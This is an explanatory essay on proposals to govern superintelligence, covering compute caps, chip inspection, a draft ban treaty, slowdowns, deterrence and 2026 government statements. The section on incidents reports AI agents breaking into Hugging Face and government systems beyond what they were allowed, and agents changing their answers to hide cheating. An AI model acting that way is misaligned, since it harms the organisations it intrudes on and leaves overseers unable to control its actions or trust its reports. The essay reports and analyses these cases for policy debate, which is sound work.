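AI inspectors would therefore count chips, which are scarce and expensive. ASML is the only company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Scher and colleagues measure computing power in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. They think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 of these and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

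Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing, since the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. One solution is to connect them with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run one, so slow cables would mostly prevent training.

Aguirre would also build some of the inspection into the chips. A chip could prove roughly where it was by answering a coded message quickly. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would place the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. A chip could also carry a permit for a fixed number of operations and stop when the permit ran out, so a regulator could respond to a breach by not renewing the permit. Executives would face criminal penalties for the worst cases of negligence, and countries that stayed out of the agreement would lose access to advanced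 chips.

Secure versions of these features don't exist yet. Scher and colleagues expect them to take another two to five years to develop, and until then inspectors would have to be on site. American nuclear power stations offer a precedent, since each has two resident government inspectors.

An agency could count every chip and still miss the danger. Aguirre accepts that computing power is only a proxy for ability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit ability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Testing it afterwards may be too late, because the dangerous model would already exist. Inspectors can at least use a compute threshold to decide which projects to examine in advance, though this works well only while the most capable models also need the most computation.

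### How long does a compute threshold last?

Aguirre proposes two hard caps that no developer could exceed. One limits the total computation behind a model to 10²⁷ operations, which in March 2025 was more than anyone had used to train one. The other limits how fast a finished model may run, to 10²⁰ operations a second. That second figure isn't a limit on training speed, but a training cluster of the same speed makes a convenient example. It would reach the total cap after:

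10²⁷ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

Such a cluster would need about 100,000 H100s working at full rated speed, and more in practice, so it would be hard to hide.

Scher and colleagues set their limit a thousand times lower, at 10²⁴ operations. Training runs above 10²² operations would need permission, and any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. They calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with a small unregistered cluster could break the lower limit fairly easily, but the higher one only slowly.

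Better algorithms undermine all these numbers because they let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls to a third of its previous level each year. The table applies that rate to a model that initially needs 10²⁷ operations.

| Years of progress | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on the 10²⁰ cluster | Time on 16 H100s |
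|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 116 days | 2,000 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 39 days | 670 years |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 11 hours | 8 years |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10²² | 3 minutes | 12 days |

If the cap stayed at 10²⁷, developers could legally build much more capable models every year. To hold capability constant, the agency would have to cut the cap by two-thirds each year, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters and eventually monitor ordinary computers. Cheaper chips would make this happen sooner.

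The ten-year row is an extrapolation. Progress might slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments, or it might jump. Scher and colleagues report that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

Aguirre knows that the caps will erode. He would let the agency lower them, and sees them as a way to gain time and some control. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments must also restrict research. Without such restrictions, their own low limit wouldn't last either. In a little over six years at the same rate of progress, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would match one that now needs 10²⁷.

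### Prohibition until conditions are met

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit with which Aguirre is affiliated, published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, but it doesn't specify how governments should enforce the ban or who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus.

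Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI wants governments to act immediately. In August 2026, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Miotti and Bilge, 2026) cited OpenAI's announcement that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability, the most dangerous rating on its own scale, in one of its models. It also cited a later Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for such ratings. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argued against waiting for another warning shot.

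Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty to show what a ban could look like in practice. They define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the working rules use numbers:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or give an existing model more than 10²³ operations of further training.
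- Training a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Within 120 days, every government must register all clusters more powerful than 16 H100s and move them into monitored facilities.
- Nobody may do research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The treaty also restricts work on better AI chips.

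Inspectors would interview researchers, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think monitoring researchers is practical because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. Each country would also accept up to 20 inspections a year of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours.

A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, could then demand closer monitoring, require the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities of a country trying to build superintelligence, even if that country had never signed. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have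 to surrender or disable its large AI clusters first.

The council is the weak point because it acts by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own soil. Scher and colleagues partly deal with this by having both countries run independent checks through their intelligence services. Members also wouldn't need the council's approval before using force. In a dispute between the two most important members, the treaty would therefore rely on deterrence.

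Legislators in the United States and Britain have also begun to propose bans, Perrigo reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Del Schlangen objects in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that Senator Sanders's bill would catch AI already in use, because by its sponsors' own account current systems have the traits it would ban.

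A numerical limit avoids arguments about traits, but the draft treaty's limit is deliberately low enough to cover existing AI. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using old models and that the treaty would allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. This is a good answer for people who already rely on AI, but a weaker one for anyone who might have benefited from better general models, a loss they accept as a consequence of the ban.

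They also accept that registering chips and tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government. They reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. Which danger is greater depends heavily on timing. The surveillance may be the smaller danger if superintelligence is a few years away, but if it is many decades away, people would be watched for a long time before the surveillance prevented anything.

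### A negotiated slowdown

In a slowdown, development continues at a pace the participants agree on. The most ambitious version is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. Developers publish all their AI research so that every government can see what is happening. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and they all advance slowly together. The countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which a government that cheated would risk losing its data centres.

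Publishing everything would also help people outside the deal. A secret project could use the latest algorithms to get more from a few hidden chips, and the leading country would give up its advantage. The AI Futures Project thinks the alternative is worse, because it doesn't expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead, or to use that lead to slow down for safety. The plan could work if governments monitored chips well enough that outsiders couldn't do much with what they read. Otherwise, publishing would shorten the delay it was meant to support.

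The group presents the plan as a story because it believes most AI policies look weaker once someone describes in detail how they would succeed. In the story, the plan succeeds imperfectly and "only in the nick of time".

Employees of AI companies made a more modest request in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on the letter on July 28, and the number of signatories later passed 1,300. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

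The letter contains no trigger, inspection system or penalty. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American policy group, try to fill some of these gaps while taking seriously the case against slowing down. Slower progress could delay new medicines and useful robots. The evidence on whether automation has sped up AI is also mixed. And politicians acting in a panic might choose a crude measure, such as the recently proposed ban on AI data centres, which would hold back harmless uses along with dangerous ones.

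Fist and Khan propose setting thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research that create severe risks. Above those thresholds, the government would encourage companies to move staff and chips into safety research or into applying AI in other fields. Innovation as a whole might not slow. Thresholds could also help people with different forecasts agree, because someone who thinks AI will never automate its own development loses little by accepting a rule that applies only if it does.

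They also want the United States to extend its lead over other countries so that it has more time to manage the risks. This goal is harder to defend because, as a reader commented, it could mean accelerating the research they want to be able to slow. It would also give China a reason to suspect that American proposals for a slowdown were a way of staying ahead.

Supporters of a ban object instead that building brakes now and using them later may mean stopping too late. Scher and colleagues argue that governments need to stop before anyone trains an AI that can automate AI research. Once such a model exists, governments would have to monitor what existing models do as well as limit new training, and that monitoring requires more intrusive checks. This is a serious problem for the letter's signatories, because by August 2026 OpenAI's agents were already doing much of its researchers' routine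 work.

### Deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a framework that could work without a treaty. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and no state would try because each would expect this response. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

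Each state would use spies to check on its rivals and would decide for itself when one had gone too far. Governments have used similar methods against nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet, a computer program that wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, assessed this approach in a March 2026 essay on slowing AI. He sees one advantage in it, which is that it could grow out of existing rivalries without anyone having to organise it. But he thinks it looks dangerously unstable, because it would stop working once a country learned to defend its projects against sabotage.

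This framework also carries a risk of mistakes. In nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after an attack, but here it would have to strike first, based on evidence about what a rival's computers might soon produce. It could easily mistake a commercial data centre for a bid for dominance, or miss a dangerous project that needed few chips. Bombing a data centre also wouldn't destroy the algorithms developed there.

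Treaties may also need deterrence, because the other members would need some way to respond if a country expelled its inspectors. An agreement can also make the threat of attack less dangerous. Under the draft treaty, an attacking state would have to say publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. Carlsmith suggests that countries could build approved data centres in places that are easy to attack. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips, which would be much less likely to start a war than missiles. Deterrence therefore looks more useful as support for an agreement than as a replacement for one.

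### A joint international project

If several countries built superintelligence together, they would have less reason to race each other. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium in 2023. Aguirre describes a later plan, *A Narrow Path*, under which a single international body would do all frontier AI development. He endorses it but thinks it would need even more political will than his own plan.

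Members of a joint project would have less need to inspect each other's work because their staff would share a laboratory. They would still have to monitor chips everywhere else, since the project would lose its monopoly if someone secretly built a rival. A joint project would therefore need most of the measures that a ban requires.

Carlsmith explains why other international frameworks might turn into something like this. Within a country, a regulator can approve aircraft without building any, and manufacturers will show it their secrets because it isn't a competitor. The United States and China have no such neutral regulator. International inspectors might need to know how an American model worked to decide whether it was safe, and the American government would expect some of them to pass that information on to China. Rivals can agree to stop much more easily than they can agree on when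 one of them may continue. They could solve this by sharing their secrets, as in Plan A, or by merging their projects.

One of Carlsmith's main worries is the concentration of power in a single project. He suggests dividing oversight between independent bodies, requiring transparency and giving the project's powers an expiry date. These safeguards might work while the project's AI was fairly weak. Once the project had a superintelligence, its leaders might be able to ignore the expiry date, and no outside project could resist them.

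Designing the controls before the project has very powerful AI could reduce this danger. The ban proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow time for that, because the possible conditions for lifting it include a cautious, globally monitored project and years of success in alignment research.

### Would restraint be good, and could it work?

Carlsmith separates the feasibility of slowing AI from its desirability, meaning whether a slowdown would be worth having if governments could start and stop it whenever they chose. People often dismiss proposals to slow AI as infeasible because they think governments will never agree.

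Even a perfect slowdown has a downside. About 0.75% of people die each year, and a safe superintelligence might save many of them. For this reason Bostrom argued in 2026 that people now alive should want a delay of a few years at most. Carlsmith, who gives future generations a lot of weight, also considers the chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation, which he puts at roughly 0.1% a year.

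Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how quickly the risk is falling. If superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and a year of safety research would reduce this to 18%, waiting is worthwhile because it removes two percentage points of risk, more than either of the other dangers adds. If a later year of research removed only half a point, the average living person would do better to go ahead, but someone who cared mainly about the survival of civilisation would still prefer to wait. Carlsmith concludes that several years of delay would probably be worthwhile, but that advocates shouldn't demand near-certainty before development resumes.

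He also questions the common view that two rivals must race whatever happens. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both hold back. Suppose you value a future your country leads at 100, a shared future at 70, a future the rival leads at 40 and extinction at 0, and that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows the average value of each outcome for your country.

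| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 63 | 16 |
| You rush | 50 | 33 |

Each side does better by rushing if its rival rushes and by holding back if its rival holds back, even without a treaty to enforce restraint. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and it gives each side a strong reason to convince the other that it will wait. The result depends on the values assumed. If a side thought a shared future was worth only 50, holding back together would be worth 45, and it would rush regardless. A government that didn't believe in the danger would also rush.

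Carlsmith worries more about feasibility. He cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given AI ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Governments can look for data centres, but a small team improving algorithms is much harder to find. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite a treaty banning it, partly because the treaty had no effective inspections.

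Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could restrict computing power well enough to gain at least a few years, and he expects those to be the most valuable years for safety research. He doubts they could keep it up for decades. Scher and colleagues want to be ready for a halt lasting decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment will be, and they would restrict research to sustain it. Being confident that nobody was doing such research would require surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself. This is their main disagreement, and it would be easier to resolve if anyone had tested how much secret research inspectors can detect.

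He is more hopeful about national laws, since a government can enforce them at home without trusting a rival. But a country that acted alone wouldn't gain much time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

### Which frameworks are specific to superintelligence?

An inspection agency would be useful for any frontier AI. Its staff could check models for hacking ability or biological risks whether or not anyone expected superintelligence, and governments could adjust its thresholds as the technology changed. Most tools for slowing development would also be useful for any frontier AI. Fist and Khan's trigger is AI taking over AI research, which could create serious risks long before a system outperformed humans at everything.

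Deterrence is much more specific to superintelligence. The threat of war over a rival's AI project is credible only if the technology could give one country dominance over the rest, which a better programming assistant would not do. A long global ban on research also makes little sense for lesser dangers that companies and governments could fix after the first accident. Countries could run a joint laboratory for ordinary AI research, as they do for physics, but they would need a reason as strong as superintelligence to forbid everyone else from competing with it.

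These more drastic frameworks would still need much of the same equipment as an inspection agency. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start now by locating AI chips, developing secure ways to monitor them and setting up emergency hotlines between Washington and Beijing. Fist and Khan also want the United States to invest in verification technology. In the meantime, a register of chips would help enforce export controls.

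## Have governments treated superintelligence as a separate problem?

Governments have mostly not treated superintelligence as a separate problem. They talked about AI a great deal in 2026. At the UN General Assembly in September, 128 of 194 statements mentioned it, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But almost all of the resulting texts are about AI that companies have already built.

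None of the main international and American texts of 2026 does all three things that treating superintelligence as a separate problem would require: naming it, setting a threshold above present systems, and placing an enforceable duty on someone.

| Text | Term used | Threshold | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409, June 2 | "Covered frontier model" | A level of hacking ability that the National Security Agency chooses | Federal agencies; developers take part voluntarily |
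| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 21 | Frontier AI | Mentions capability thresholds but sets none | Nobody |
| White House pledge, September 29 | "Super intelligence", as a new name for AI | None reported | The companies that signed, but only "morally" |
| US renaming order, September 29 | "Super intelligence", defined as AI | None | Federal agencies, in their choice of words |
| Paris declaration, November 9 | Frontier models | Asks for evaluations that keep up with new models | Nobody in law |

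### The incidents behind the activity

The incidents that alarmed governments all involved existing systems. The best known is the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions over five days. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that OpenAI's agents were also involved in an incident in May, and that Anthropic reported four cases of its Claude models reaching other organisations' systems during tests. In September, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database.

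OpenAI's agents also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Görgen (2026) recounts in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the company didn't notice the intrusions and that researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found them.

Breaking into a website doesn't require superintelligence. These incidents were failures to contain and monitor agents. Secure test environments, better monitoring and prompt reporting could prevent many of them, so it made sense for governments to ask for those first. But some of the behaviour would be more worrying in a stronger system. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that agents had changed their answers to hide their cheating. People caught these agents but might not catch a more capable one.

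### The Call for Control

The main diplomatic response was a one-page statement led by Finland and Norway, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It appeared on September 21 with 22 signatories: the president of the European Commission, and leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including two from Finland. By the next day, 21 countries and the Commission had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not. Other leaders could still sign.

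The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. The call for mandatory testing has no legal force, since each leader's country would have to pass its own law to require the tests.

Their last request, which bears most on superintelligence, is for UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such a body would be useful for abilities that AI doesn't have yet, which could include running AI research without people or outperforming whole organisations. It isn't needed to deal with the agents of 2026, which have already caused incidents.

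But the leaders didn't name a threshold or say who would measure it. They also gave the proposed institution no power at the meeting beyond convening it. If governments began negotiating only after AI had crossed the threshold, they could still be negotiating when it crossed the next one. The talks on autonomous weapons took 13 years to reach an agreement to start drafting. The power to convene a meeting would help much more if states had agreed beforehand what they would have to do when AI crossed each threshold.

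Campaigners described the week in stronger terms than the signatories had. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) appeared under a headline in which world leaders "call to rein in superintelligence race", but the Call for Control doesn't use the word "superintelligence". Aguirre wants licences before development as well as before release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, none of which the leaders asked for.

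### What speakers asked the Security Council for

On September 23, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Experts and executives briefed the Council, and then governments made statements. The table draws on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) for the briefings and on press accounts for the government statements.

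| Speaker | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Licences for frontier AI; a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them; agreements that promote AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast incident reporting; secure channels for sharing threats |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements everyone can support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons; ways to verify commitments; common tests for misuse and loss of control |
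| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Compulsory sharing of complete records of what agents did; more use of open-source AI |
| France | Common rules within the UN; AI capabilities that grow no faster than people's ability to control them |
| China | More open-source cooperation; public oversight of technology companies |
| Britain | Safe AI, transparent companies and better protection against accidents |
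| United States | No global governance and no pause |
| Russia | National decisions about how to keep AI under control; talks between governments, by consensus |

Nearly every item would apply to models already in use. Amodei came closest to discussing superintelligence when he warned that capabilities might accelerate beyond developers' ability to control them. But his remedies were tests, verification and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents. Altman said companies shouldn't build a system without strong evidence that they could align and monitor it. He asked governments for much less than the international inspectorate he and his colleagues had proposed in 2023.

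The executives may have kept their requests modest for tactical reasons, since a proposal for an inspectorate had no chance with the American delegation present. Incident reporting is also a reasonable first step, because governments can't set a sensible threshold without knowing what AI systems are doing. Still, an ambassador who relied on these requests would have left with only a list of improvements to the present system.

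The speakers also disagreed about who should have powerful AI. Bengio wanted governments to license it. Delangue thought the greatest danger was an "asymmetry" of power, both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted open-source tools to spread AI more widely, and he warned that science-fiction imagery could frighten people into bad decisions. He had direct experience of the danger, since his company had been the victim of the July attack.

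Bengio rejected the companies' claim that competition keeps them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said. Altman told the Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. But ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models in the week after they first called for pacing.

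### The American, Chinese and British positions

The American position hardly moved between February and September. At a summit in New Delhi in February, before the summer's incidents, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. On September 22, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. The next day, Kratsios warned the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He added that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, according to 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

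Trump's reasons were economic and strategic. He said America was far ahead of China and would stay there, and he didn't want to stifle something that would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". He treats AI's importance as a reason to avoid outside limits, though it might also lead a government to want special institutions for AI.

The United States does accept some agreements. The Center on International Cooperation counts a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents among the main developments of the UN meetings. A deal on incidents is much narrower than one on superintelligence would be. But most of the proposed frameworks depend on these two governments, so a working channel between them could matter more than another statement from countries that don't build the most capable models.

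China presented itself as the supporter of international rules. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against powers that used their lead in AI to pursue "digital hegemony" and said AI should be "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He was more concerned with who gets access to AI than with how capable it might become. China's support for global governance also hasn't been tested by a demand that would require sacrifice, such as letting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. If open-source cooperation expanded to include the most powerful models, a later limit on superintelligence would be harder to enforce.

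Britain's position changed more. At the Council's AI debate in September 2025, David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, expected "super-powerful AI" to flood people's lives and said the only way forward was "resilience", according to the United Nations record. A year later, Britain's foreign secretary told the Council that people would get AI's enormous benefits only with regulation. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Yet Britain had not joined the Call for Control by September 22, and it wasn't on the first list of signatories in Paris either. It may want to avoid texts the United States dislikes so that it can act as a broker.

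### What Washington did with the word "superintelligence"

The United States is the only major government to have used the term "superintelligence" officially, but it uses it to mean AI in general. At the Security Council, the American delegation called the United States the leader in "frontier superintelligence". On September 29, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The order gives SI the existing legal definition of AI, which could include a program that recommends films. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the only consultation the order cites was a poll of Trump's followers on Truth Social, in which 65% preferred the name to "superior intelligence".

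The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until November 28, to draft a legal definition for Congress and advise whether that definition should replace the existing definition of AI. If "super intelligence" came to mean all AI in American law, a later Congress that wanted to restrict systems far beyond human ability would need another term, or it might accidentally ban a great deal of ordinary software.

On the same day, AI executives signed a separate agreement at a White House lunch. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) calls it an "SI accord". Trump posted pages with his signature and those of Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk. The pledge is "morally binding" and encourages companies to put controls in place during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions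 and hire an outside auditor.

Görgen, who strongly criticises the pledge, points out that the auditor's reports would go to an independent committee, which Zuckerberg explained was each company's own board of directors. No public authority would receive the reports or be able to impose a penalty. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but didn't say what they would be.

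An outside audit is still better than none, and a director who reads a damning one may find it harder to approve a release. But the pledge responds to the summer's intrusions, and the measures Görgen describes would not limit how capable a model could become or how much of its successor it could build.

Executive Order 14409, an earlier order that Trump signed on June 2, set a narrow threshold based on how well models can hack. It requires agencies to protect government systems against AI-enabled attacks and work with companies on security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The text in the Federal Register also directs agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers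 can ask the government whether a model they are building meets that standard, but they don't have to.

This resembles the capability thresholds in proposals for governing superintelligence, because it depends on what a model can do and not on how much computing power went into it. But it measures only one kind of ability, and OpenAI's warning about "critical" hacking ability suggests that current models may already have it. The order gives the government some practice at setting such a threshold, which could later help it set one for automated AI research. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that didn't want the government to examine its models could decline.

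### Bills and debates in legislatures

Legislators have come closer than presidents and prime ministers to treating superintelligence separately, but only in proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, that matches or exceeds people in most domains, and that might be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. The last condition is close to recursive self-improvement, but a system that only matches people in most domains is closer to AGI than to what Bostrom and colleagues would call superintelligence.

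Senator Sanders's proposed ban, which critics say would cover current systems, has a similar problem. Both bills show how hard it is to write a legal definition that only a future system would meet. A low threshold would make the law apply to existing products, while a high one may be impossible to test before the dangerous system exists.

The FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan safety bill of July 2026, was still before Congress in mid-October, when Anthropic's rival draft became public. None of these bills appears to have become law by early December. Any that haven't passed by January 3, 2027, when the present Congress ends, will lapse.

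In early 2026, Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence, the most drastic option. Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris declaration addressed a moratorium directly. The debate created no legal duties.

### The Paris declaration

On November 9, France brought together governments, companies and research groups in support of another statement, the Paris Call for AI safety. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as its first signatories. All except France had already signed the Call for Control. The other 16 countries that had signed that earlier call by September 22, including Germany, were not on the first Paris list, and neither were the United States, China or Britain. The declaration remained open to new signatories.

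Ten companies signed, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. Google, Meta, Musk's xAI and all Chinese developers were missing from the first list. Two of the leading developers therefore signed without some of their main competitors, which could gain an advantage if safety measures take time or money.

The declaration describes how to evaluate models in more detail than the September statement does. Its signatories agree to build a common framework for testing frontier models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and create a public repository that might hold testing tools and methods. The framework would focus on misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on the risks of growing autonomy and misalignment, including loss of control. It would make countries' findings easier to compare and could show how quickly dangerous abilities were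 growing, which any future threshold would depend on.

Signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluators checking their compliance. A company's duties would therefore depend on national law, and the commitment adds little where a government has no such standard. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the companies promised mechanisms for shutting models down, but the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak.

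The Paris signatories could fairly reply that a voluntary framework can help prepare for a compulsory one. Testing methods take time to develop, and a legislature can't require a test that nobody knows how to run. However, the declaration doesn't commit its signatories to adopting a compulsory framework.

### New institutions or extended rules?

Governments are mainly extending rules for today's AI. They are asking for safety tests, audits and incident reports, all of which would be worth having even if AI never became much more capable.

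The extension may reach far, because the frontier moves as AI improves. A law on frontier AI written in 2026 would still apply to a superintelligence in 2032, as long as the law's definition of frontier AI kept pace with the technology. A government that dislikes speculation can therefore cover superintelligence without mentioning it. This is probably the best argument for the present approach, which also avoids the trouble that the bills in Congress have had with definitions.

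But a rule can apply to a system and still fail to control it. Reporting an incident afterwards is acceptable for a stolen password but could be too late for a system that nobody can shut down. Tests and audits also depend on people being able to judge what a system is doing, and Rost expects superintelligence to undermine that ability.

The institution proposed in the Call for Control is the clearest exception. Its founders could design it for abilities that don't exist yet and set it up before it is needed. So far, though, it is only a proposal that about twenty governments want the UN's members to explore. A Standards Authority for Frontier AI may open sooner. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning it since July, and Görgen says they hope to launch it by early 2027. The companies would own it, and its planned work includes deciding how they should report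 their own incidents.

Britain's G20 presidency offers governments a chance to go further, because the group includes the United States and China as well as several signatories of the Call for Control. The G20 works by consensus, so the American government would have to accept any agreement Burnham brokered. A treaty creating a global regulator therefore seems unachievable. Governments might still agree on which abilities should trigger an emergency meeting, since this would build on the existing deal between the United States and China about incidents and leave both countries free to refuse anything proposed at the meeting.
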